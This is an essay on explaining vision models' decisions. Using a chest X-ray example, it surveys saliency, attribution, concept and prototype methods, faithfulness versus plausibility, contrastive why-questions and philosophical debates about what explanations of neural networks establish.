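# What an explanation of a vision model's decision should establish, and how success is judged

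## Background: vision models and the explanations offered for them

A computer vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as the name of an object or the probability of a disease. Most current models are neural networks, which developers train on labelled images instead of programming rule by rule. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. The trained network may be very accurate, but people cannot read the reasons for its decisions from its millions of weights. The field of explainable AI tries to supply those reasons. Much of the demand comes from uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where a wrong answer can injure someone.

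### From pixels to a label

An image enters the model as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour image). In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the usual design as g(f(x)). A feature extractor f turns the image x into numbers that record patterns in it, and a classifier g turns those numbers into an answer.

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) presents a typical vision model, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 121 layers. The layers produce "feature maps", small grids that record how strongly a pattern occurs at each place in the image. Early layers tend to detect edges and textures, while later layers detect larger structures. The last layer combines the resulting features into a single score, which a function called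 the sigmoid converts to a probability between 0 and 1. Someone then has to choose the threshold above which the probability counts as "pneumonia".

Models that choose among many labels compute one score per label and usually convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) note in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the probability of one label can rise simply because the scores of the others fall. An explanation of a label's probability may therefore differ from an explanation of its score.

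A vision-language model also handles text. MedCLIP, which Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) study in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, has one encoder for images and another for text. Both map their input into the same space, so the closeness of an X-ray to a phrase such as "pneumonia" can serve as the score. Other vision-language models feed the image features into a language model, which writes an answer word by word. A user can ask such a model about the image and then ask it to explain its answer.

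### One X-ray, two cues

The running example is an X-ray that a classifier labels "pneumonia". The image shows a cloudy patch in the lung, which a radiologist would look for, and a metal marker in the corner, of a style that one hospital uses and another does not. Either could have raised the pneumonia score.

The X-ray example is invented, but the same difficulty occurs in practice. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a CheXNet-type network on images from two hospital systems. The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave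 an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third.

To test whether the difference between hospitals was the cause, they built artificial training sets. When both hospitals had 5% pneumonia, the network scored about the same on images from those hospitals (0.739) as on images from the third site (0.732). When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the score rose to 0.899 at the two training hospitals and fell to 0.641 at the third site. This is good evidence that the network learned to use the hospital of origin as a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

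Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images. The heatmaps that highlighted metal markers came from that network, not from the pneumonia detector, so the evidence about the marker is weaker than retellings of the study sometimes suggest. On average, 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with near certainty, so the marker in the example represents a class of cues, most of them much harder to see.

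### What each kind of explanation would return

The most common kind of explanation is the heatmap, which colours the X-ray according to how important each pixel or region was for the decision. The colour might fall on the lung, on the marker or on both. The definition of importance depends on the method.

The oldest method described here uses the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues calculate how much a slight change in each pixel would change the class score, which takes a single backward pass through the network. A bright spot in the resulting map marks pixels to which the score is sensitive, but it does not directly measure how much those pixels contributed to the score.

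Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), works on the feature maps of a late layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight for that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part. The resulting heatmap is coarse. In a network like CheXNet, the last maps are 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the X-ray. That is enough to tell the lung from the corner of the image, but perhaps not the marker from the shoulder beside it.

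*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which compares the X-ray with a baseline, usually a black image. The method moves in small steps from the baseline to the X-ray, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images, which is one of several axioms the paper uses to justify the method. Because of the multiplication, a pixel that is black in the X-ray scores zero against a black baseline, however the network uses it.

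LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of the network. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) propose in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels. It greys out random selections of them and records the network's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, with one weight per superpixel, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that LIME can score only the regions defined by the segmentation. If the marker and the shoulder fall in one superpixel, they share one weight.

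SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), reveals the features one after another and credits each with the resulting change in the model's output, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose the probability of pneumonia is 0.1 with both patch and marker hidden, 0.2 with only the patch visible, 0.6 with only the marker visible and 0.9 with both visible. The patch adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its score is 0.2. The marker adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its score is 0.6. The two scores add up to the full rise of 0.8. With many features there are too many orders to compute, so SHAP has to approximate. It also has to replace the features it hides with something, and the scores depend on that choice.

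Concept methods explain a model's decisions in terms that people already use. With TCAV, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, an analyst gathers example images of a concept, such as X-rays with a hospital marker, and contrasting images without it. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the network's internal activations, which gives a direction representing "marker". The analyst then checks whether a step in that direction raises the pneumonia score. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes one version of the final score that averages this effect over all images the model assigns to the class, so it reflects "pneumonia" decisions in general more than the decision on a single X-ray. Such methods have found shortcuts. When *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026)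 applied one to a model that had to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays, a concept named "wiring" ranked near the top. It responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

A counterfactual image is an altered copy that the model labels differently. In the example, it could be the same X-ray with a clear lung or without the marker. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained image generators to turn COVID-negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs and frequently added or removed markers and annotations. The classifiers reliably labeled the altered images differently. But when several features change at once, the image alone cannot show which changes affected the label.

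Prototype networks have the explanation built in. ProtoPNet (Chen, Li and colleagues, *This Looks Like That*, 2018) learns a set of typical image parts, called prototypes, compares each with every location in a new image and computes the label from the weighted similarities. Each prototype corresponds to the nearest patch of a training image (*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, 2020). In the X-ray example, ProtoPNet might match the corner of the X-ray with the corner of a training X-ray. The user still has to guess whether the similarity lies in the metal, the brightness or something else.

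Some researchers look for the features inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, where each item ideally matches one recognisable thing. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies this to chest X-rays in which every case of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, also has a chest drain. For each feature, a model receives a row of X-rays marked where the feature fires most, and classifies the marked structure as a spurious cue or not. For the pneumonia example, the output might be a list with "cloudy lung tissue" weakly active and "corner marker" strongly active. A circuit also traces which features feed into which others on the way to the score.

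It is not always possible to label what happens inside a network. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, to successive layers of MedCLIP's image encoder to see at what depth it became confident. Boland and colleagues had earlier planted artificial cues in training images and found that noise spread over the whole image showed up in early layers and a small red square in later ones. Pedersen and colleagues expected real cues to follow the same pattern, with scanner noise appearing early and chest drains late. But one scanner's images also had an "R" in the corner, and the probes' confidence curves could not be used to tell which kind of cue the model was using.

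Finally, a vision-language model can write a rationale for its label, such as "There is an opacity in the lower right lung, consistent with pneumonia." Anyone who knows the vocabulary can read it. But the model generates this sentence the same way it generates any other text, and this procedure doesn't guarantee that the sentence describes what produced the label.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

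Most of these outputs can be wrong in a way the reader cannot see. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language software, but their terms are now common in vision too. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its explanations will sound human, but they may have no connection with the model they are supposed to explain.

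Now suppose one method colours the lung in the example X-ray and another colours the marker. The lung heatmap looks right because a radiologist would point there, but it is false if the network responded to the marker. One of CheXNet's published heatmaps raises this doubt in a real case. The patient has a collapsed lung and a chest tube, and a radiologist's caption credits the model with detecting "the abnormal lung". Chest tubes treat collapsed lungs, so the tube predicts the label. Pedersen and colleagues cite later work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a network trained on the same image collection reached an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with chest tubes and only 0.770 on those without. The caption may still be right about that patient, but the position of the colour is not enough to show it.

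DeGrave and colleagues found marker heatmaps of this sort for their COVID-19 classifiers and showed that the classifiers really used the markers. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Such a heatmap looks like a mistake, so a developer might discard the method that produced it, even though it had correctly identified something the classifier used.

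Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people act on it. They imagine a judge who relies on a false account of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend. A physician who sees the lung highlighted is in a similar position, and will be more inclined to trust a network that fails at the next hospital. Even so, researchers often grade new methods by how well the output agrees with what people would have marked. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) criticises this habit (XAI is explainable AI). Perfect faithfulness is probably too much to expect, because an explanation simplifies and so leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure degrees of faithfulness.

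### Three open questions

An explanation can be correct about the training data, the disease or the network. "The marker goes with pneumonia" is true of the training data if most of the X-rays with that marker came from a hospital full of pneumonia patients, but it is false as a statement about the disease. Faithfulness concerns a separate question, which is whether the statement is true of the network.

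Ribeiro and colleagues noted that whether an explanation is intelligible depends on its audience, and that a machine learning specialist can interpret things a layperson cannot. Knowledge of the data also matters. A highlight on the marker means a lot to an engineer who knows that the images came from two hospitals, but very little to a patient.

Studying a heatmap more closely can't show whether an explanation is correct or merely plausible. When the heatmap highlights the wrong region, either the network or the explanation method may be at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test that reliably distinguished the two. Conceptual arguments, proofs, tests on models, experiments on people and cases from practical use each rely on a different idea of success, so each kind of evidence has to be weighed separately.

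## Arguments about which question an explanation answers

To judge whether an explanation is correct, we need to know which question it answers, because the same heatmap can be a correct answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. Someone who asks why a network labeled an X-ray "pneumonia" may want to know why it didn't choose "healthy", or why it didn't choose some other lung disease. They may also want to know about the network, the images it learned from, or the patient's lungs.

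### "Why P?" and "why P rather than Q?"

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. For him, a why-question has a topic (the fact to explain), a contrast class (the alternatives the asker has in mind) and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of consideration counts as an answer. Two people can therefore ask different questions in the same words.

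Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, illustrates the contrast with a race that Johnson wins at high altitude. If Johnson does particularly well at altitude and Christie does not, the altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won. It does not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won if Williams does particularly well at altitude too. The altitude helped Johnson in either case, but whether it explains his win depends on the alternative outcome, which philosophers call the foil.

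Philosophers have proposed different tests for a good answer to the question of why P happened rather than Q, the foil. On David Lewis's test, as Lipton presents it, a cause of P does not explain the contrast if it would also have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lipton's own condition, which *In Memoriam Peter Lipton* quotes, is that one must "cite a causal difference between P and not-Q", meaning a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen.

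In the running example, a radiologist can justify "pneumonia rather than healthy lungs" by pointing to the cloudy patch. Oedema, a build-up of fluid often caused by heart failure, also makes lungs look cloudy. To justify "pneumonia rather than oedema", the radiologist needs other evidence, perhaps that the cloudiness affects only one part of one lung.

The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose a network chooses among three labels and adds up the following contributions (the numbers are invented):

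| | Pneumonia score | Oedema score | Healthy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Corner marker | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 0 |

A heatmap of the pneumonia score colours the patch more strongly than the marker, 3 against 2. This is a fair answer to "why pneumonia rather than healthy?" but a wrong answer to "why pneumonia rather than oedema?", because the patch raises the pneumonia and oedema scores equally and the marker accounts for the entire difference between them.

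A heatmap of the pneumonia probability would look different again. With softmax, the gradient of the logarithm of a label's probability equals the gradient of that label's score minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the scores. Here the probabilities are about 88% for pneumonia, 12% for oedema and under 1% for healthy. Oedema has nearly all the remaining probability, so the calculation mostly contrasts pneumonia with oedema. Strengthening the marker slightly raises the pneumonia probability about fourteen times as much as strengthening the patch by the same proportion. A developer who switches from scores to probabilities therefore changes which question the heatmap answers, probably without noticing.

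Heatmaps rarely come with a foil, an alternative outcome to compare the decision with. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the basic version as the gradient of the output for the predicted class, which includes no alternative. Integrated gradients uses a black image for comparison, so it explains why the network's score differs from its score for a black image, a question few physicians would ask. A counterfactual image does better because it shows a change that would have led to a specific other label.

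With plain gradients, a user can contrast two labels by computing a map for each and subtracting one from the other, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. This fails with finished Grad-CAM heatmaps because Grad-CAM has already discarded the negative values, so the subtraction has to come before that step. It also doesn't work for a network like CheXNet, which has a single pneumonia score. Its only foil is "not pneumonia", which covers both oedema and healthy lungs. To ask about oedema, a user would have to compare the X-ray with another patient's X-ray that shows oedema, and look for something that raised the score in one and is missing from the other. Lipton's condition is well suited to this kind of contrast, which is between two images rather than two labels.

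Gijsbers (2018) discusses whether every explanation is contrastive, which remains disputed, but the point about heatmaps holds either way. In the invented network, the full table of contributions contains the answer for every contrast, and no choice of foil makes any number in it false. The foil determines which numbers to report. A single heatmap is a problem because it shows only one column of the table, and readers have to assume that this column answers their question.

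Besides naming a foil, an explanation must specify what counts as relevant. Van Fraassen puts so few limits on the relevance relation that, with an odd enough choice, almost anything could count as an explanation of anything else. Attribution methods have a milder form of this problem. One defines importance as sensitivity to a tiny change and another as the effect of greying out a region, but both show importance in the same colours.

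### The network, its training data and the disease

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Questions about the training data must be distinguished from questions about either, as the hospital marker showed.

Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* discusses a medical case that shows why the difference matters. Researchers trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk of dying, and it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Their risk was low because of the way hospitals already treated them. It is therefore true that asthma lowers the network's predicted risk and that patients with asthma died less often in the records, but it would be false and dangerous to conclude that asthma protects people against pneumonia.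 The researchers also wanted the network to help plan treatment, and it failed for that purpose even though it had found a real regularity.

Conversely, in the X-ray example, "cloudy lung tissue is a sign of pneumonia" is true of the disease and of any reasonable collection of X-rays, but false as an account of a network that relies on the marker. A network can also use a suppressor variable, which by itself is unrelated to the label in the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that models trained on randomised data may memorise it without learning to generalise. Each output of such a network has a cause inside the network, but that cause doesn't reflect any pattern in the disease.

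Training data can also explain a model's behavior. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, gives the example of face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. If someone asks why the gap was so large rather than much smaller, the answer is that the training images mostly showed people with light skin. Developers reduced the gap considerably by making the data more representative. A heatmap of a single face could not have answered that question. Zech and colleagues' artificial training sets served the same purpose for pneumonia detection.

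Some philosophers hold that a network can help us understand only the data. Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, examine how a network's hidden layers can improve understanding of a phenomenon. In a passage that Sullivan quotes, they propose that such a model is used to understand the relationships among the features that the data represent. On this view, it is inappropriate to expect the model to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan accepts this for some contexts but objects that scientists usually study relationships in data to learn about something else. Both positions fit the asthma case, since the network revealed a relationship in the records but the doctors needed to know about the patients.

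### What connects a network to the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can understand a phenomenon through a network whose workings they do not understand, provided that enough evidence connects the network to the phenomenon. Sullivan calls a shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty" and holds that it is the main obstacle to understanding, rather than the network's opacity.

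The argument begins with a transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two types of coins on a checkerboard to represent two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The rule explains how the simulation works, and the board shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. But the model cannot explain why real cities are segregated without evidence that people actually move for this reason. Limited evidence of that kind appeared many years later, and the same simulation could then explain something about cities that it could not explain before.

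Sullivan also argues that some implementation details can stay hidden without any loss of understanding. It doesn't matter whether someone runs Schelling's model on a board or a computer, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know whether a program computes factorials with a loop or with a function that calls itself.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking the appearance of moles to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least for the mostly white population represented in its training data.

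The "deep patient" network predicts future illnesses from medical records, but it was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often people were tested did not distinguish those who would develop it. If they were right, the network's predictions partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests. The network can suggest hypotheses about disease, but it cannot yet explain why patients fall ill.

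The last network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. When it compared one gay and one straight person, with five photos of each, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and facial features. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Of the networks discussed, this one has the weakest link to the phenomenon it is meant to explain, so it provides the least understanding.

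This comparison supports only part of the conclusion. All three networks are opaque, but the evidence surrounding them differs, so the comparison can show that the evidence matters. Showing that opacity doesn't matter would require comparing networks with equally good evidence and different degrees of opacity.

The analogy with factorials is even weaker, because a programmer who does not know how the code computes a factorial still knows exactly which function it computes. Nobody has a comparable description of the function a pneumonia network computes. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be more than 10^15,000 possible images of the size CheXNet takes, far too many to list with their outputs.

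The X-ray studies also raise a problem for the melanoma example. Radiologists have good evidence that cloudy lungs can indicate pneumonia, just as dermatologists have good evidence about moles, yet Zech and colleagues' network learned to use the hospital of origin. Established knowledge about a type of image therefore does not guarantee that a given network uses the same features as the experts. Sullivan allows for this and suggests using saliency maps to catch, for example, a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow. But the argument then depends on those maps being at least roughly faithful.

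Zech and colleagues' work supports Sullivan, because they found the pneumonia network's shortcut using images from a third hospital and artificial training sets, without needing a map of the network. Sullivan's later reply to Shech and Tamir makes this kind of evidence central and recommends validating models through external connections and robustness checks. On this account, how much of the network one has to understand depends on what one wants to know. This version of the argument seems right. A hospital can learn whether a network will work on its patients without knowing how it works, but that does not mean the hospital can explain an individual diagnosis.

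In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart asks what it would take for a network's prediction to come with an explanation. He uses a broad definition of understanding that draws on several philosophical theories. Under it, a scientist understands why something happened only if they have a roughly correct explanation, accept it for good reasons, and can draw inferences from it. Beisbart then reconstructs the network's prediction as an argument with two premises: the input describes the situation correctly, and the network's function correctly maps such inputs to outputs. The conclusion is that the output is correct. There might be a law, a cause or a mechanism behind the second premise, but a scientist who has only trained and run the network cannot tell.

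A conventional weather simulation is different because its programmers put the laws of fluid motion into it. Beisbart also considers a network that learned Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits of the planets. Its designers had made certain connections stand for forces and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Most vision networks have no comparable knowledge built in. Beisbart's conclusion is compatible with much of Sullivan's, since Beisbart accepts that scientists can use a network to infer explanatory information as part of a wider investigation.

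Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats networks as highly idealised toy models, similar to Schelling's board. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that networks, unlike toy models, have an empirical basis from the start because they learn from observations. Jensen thinks Sullivan has misidentified what scientists lack. In Jensen's view, networks find real dependencies, but scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind them, which Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty".

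The asthma case fits Jensen's description better than Sullivan's original one. More data from the same hospitals would only have confirmed that patients with asthma did well, but the doctors needed to know that treatment was the reason. The face network fits less well, because its training photographs came from dating websites and it is doubtful whether the pattern would hold elsewhere.

*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) goes further and questions whether an ordinary network represents anything in the world the way a scientific model does. Scientists normally connect a model to the world by interpreting its parts, which users of ordinary networks do not do. The paper proposes that building theory into the network's architecture could partly make up for this, which agrees with Beisbart's gravitation example.

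### One problem or many

If both the foil and the subject of a why-question can vary, explaining a model may not be a single problem that one method could solve. People want explanations for different reasons. A developer wants to find shortcuts, a physician wants to know whether to believe a particular label, a patient may want grounds to contest it, and a scientist hopes to learn about the disease. A short formula might satisfy the developer, who can see what the model depends on, but the scientist might learn nothing from it about why those variables matter.

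Some of these aims may not require an explanation at all. Testing a network at another hospital shows whether it works there, and counting its errors shows whether it makes more of them for one group of patients. This is a good reason to ask what an explanation is for before producing one. But a developer cannot learn from an error count what to change, and a patient who contests a label needs to know about that label rather than the network's average performance.

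Chaszczewicz argues from the history of explanation methods for images, text and graphs that there is no reliable all-purpose method. The paper finds the same pattern in all three areas. Researchers introduce a method and demonstrate it in a simple setting, with no guarantee that it works on real tasks. Later tests cast doubt on it. Then other researchers find fault with the tests, and users still cannot tell which version to trust for their purpose.

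For text, researchers used a language model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, to measure each word's importance. In one example, the model reads that John and Sandra each went to the garden, then has to answer where Sandra is. It gives the most weight to "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, but researchers could move that weight to "garden" in the sentence about John and get almost the same output. Others objected that altering the weights for one example at a time does not produce a complete alternative model. When they trained one for a whole dataset, its weights stayed closer to the original ones than the individually altered weights had. Further studies found that whether attention weights reflect importance depends on the language task.

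These histories show that researchers have often recommended methods for uses they had not tested. It is less clear whether they show that explanation is many problems. A map that barely changes when the network changes fails as an account of the network, whatever its intended use, so its failure reflects a defect in the method rather than conflicting purposes. The dispute about attention is better evidence, because part of the disagreement was about whether an alternative should mean different weights for one text or a different model. Three case histories also cannot rule out that someone will find a general method.

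Buijsman suggests basing a general notion of explanation on counterfactual dependence, meaning how one thing would have differed if another had. The output depends on the input, and the function the network computes depends on the training data and procedure. Buijsman denies that these relations are strictly causal, on the view that a network is an abstract mathematical object, like other software, and that the causal processes take place in the computer that runs it. The distinction matters little in practice, because the easiest way to find out what the network would have done with another input is to run it on that input. The answer holds as long as the code and hardware work properly.

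This notion is broad enough to cover both swapping the markers on two X-rays and changing the mix of hospitals in the training set, since both test what depends on what. But one still has to decide what to vary and what to compare it with. The network may respond differently to removing the marker, replacing it with another hospital's marker, and covering it with a grey square. Conclusions about the disease also require further evidence, because erasing a cloudy patch from an X-ray may change the network's label but does not change the patient's lungs.

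Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside networks. They argue that a network that has learned to generalise contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour in the computations it performs on its learned representations. An outside explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the network's outputs is not enough. By this standard, the two factorial programs that Sullivan treats as interchangeable would need different explanations, because they reach the same number by different steps.

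The proposal has the advantage that correctness no longer depends on who is asking. A physician and an engineer may need different parts of the account, but a false part is false for both. The claim that the network relied on the lung can be wrong even if nobody asked why the network chose its answer rather than oedema. The proposal gives less guidance on which parts to report, and a complete record of every computation would meet its standard perfectly. It also assumes that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge is a conjecture. They concede that some networks may instead have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

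Ayonrinde and Jaburi also limit their claim to explanations of networks and treat applications such as diagnosis as secondary. Within that limit, the case for a single notion is fairly strong. Suppose a test shows that the marker, not the cloudy patch, produced the pneumonia label. The engineer can use that finding to change the training data, and the physician can use it to disregard the label. The patient may still have pneumonia, and someone has to examine the lungs to find out.

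## Arguments about who must understand an explanation

An explanation of a vision model's decision must be more than true, because a true one is always available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call it the "straightforward explanation", a complete record of the arithmetic that leads from one input to one output. For the example X-ray, it would list every pixel value, multiplication and addition, and the final score. This record would be a formal proof that the network gives this score for this image.

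Nobody could follow a complete record of the network's computation. A network of CheXNet's design performs nearly three billion multiplications per image, so a reader who checked one per second without a break would need about 90 years. Even then, the reader would not know whether the marker on the X-ray affected the decision. Finding out would require a second record, made from the same X-ray without the marker, and a way to compare the two.

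The record still meets the four conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It is about the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, gives a causal chain without gaps and makes testable predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that an explanation can be valid without being good.

### What a good explanation needs besides truth

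Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their further criteria, which they call explanatory virtues, from the philosophy of science. They were responding partly to a case in which two research teams explained the same model by contradictory mechanisms, although each explanation looked valid. Of about a dozen virtues, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations.

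They distinguish several measures of simplicity, including the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. The choice matters for sparse autoencoders, whose developers usually count how many dictionary items are active at once. When Ayonrinde and other colleagues measured description length instead, they gained a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary and avoided needlessly splitting one feature into several.

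An explanation is fruitful if it assigns a high probability to observations that were not available when someone devised it. Checking for this resembles testing a network on images it was not trained on.

An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the observations it was built to fit, and k(E) is E's complexity. Suppose an analyst's explanation is "the marker raises the pneumonia score", and a few X-rays don't fit it. The analyst adds "except on images from portable scanners". If the exception takes 20 bits to write and improves the fit by 5 bits, the total falls by 15 bits, and the exception seems ad hoc. If it improves the fit by 50 bits, the total rises by 30 bits, so the original explanation was easy to vary and the amended one is better.

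The complete record does badly on all three virtues. It compresses nothing and predicts nothing about other images. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count it as easy to vary, because slightly changing one weight usually leaves the network's performance the same. That is debatable, since a record with one altered weight would misdescribe the actual network even if the label stayed the same.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the explanatory virtues are signs of truth, not just conveniences for the reader. This is convincing for fruitfulness, because nobody can adjust an explanation in advance to fit results they have not seen. Similarly, an explanation that is hard to vary can't easily be adjusted to excuse a failure.

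The case for simplicity is weaker. An account with few adjustable parts is less likely to fit the tests by luck, so simplicity is some evidence of truth when researchers have tested only a few images. But the complete record is true and extremely complex, and a network may rely on many cues. Zech and colleagues' network, for example, could use most regions of the image to identify the hospital, so the much simpler account that it relies on the marker would have been wrong.

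A method called compact proofs ties an explanation's brevity more closely to its truth. A researcher turns the explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some value. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. A shorter proof has to skip calculations, and it can skip them safely only if the explanation is right about what they contribute. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models, so for a pneumonia network, simplicity mainly helps the reader.

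Even for that purpose, counting bits is not enough. In their companion paper on the philosophy of these explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also consider "alien concepts", which a network might rely on but no human could grasp. An explanation that used such concepts would not help anyone understand the network, however short it was.

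### Must an approximate explanation be wrong?

Any explanation that people can follow leaves out most of the model's computation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that this makes such explanations unreliable. She considers explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate a "black box", a model too complicated or too secret for people to inspect. If the simpler model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so the two must differ somewhere. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

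Agreement about outputs isn't enough either, because an explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history.

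Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

The argument against explanations establishes only that a simple model cannot replace a complicated one everywhere without error. An incomplete statement can still be true. For example, "removing the marker lowers this X-ray's score from 0.9 to 0.2" can be exactly right while leaving out nearly everything else about the network. Rudin also says that a black box with a completely faithful explanation would be interpretable. The complete record is a counterexample for a single image, since it is perfectly faithful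 and nobody can understand it.

The alternative, an interpretable model, is also harder to apply to images. Rudin's best evidence comes from data whose columns already mean something, such as age, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin maintains that some interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy, and ProtoPNet is an attempt at this. But its users still have to guess why the model treats two image patches as similar. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* adds that researchers must check the faithfulness of such built-in explanations too. A hospital that chose an interpretable model would avoid the errors of a separate explanation that only imitates the model, but it would still have to test the built-in explanations.

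### Explanations as idealisations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that methods such as LIME misrepresent the network but denies that this disqualifies them. Scientists also explain things with models that contain deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats molecules as if they did not interact. Biologists use a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food.

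Fleisher argues that LIME's distortions can serve the same purposes as idealizations in science. Its linear formula is simple enough to read. Greying out part of a picture can show that the part made no important difference, much as the gas law sets the effect of molecular interactions to zero. LIME also considers only images close to the original, to focus on one of the network's many patterns. For the example X-ray, it might show that greying out the corner lowers the score but greying out the shoulder doesn't. A developer could learn something true from this even though the network computes nothing like LIME's formula.

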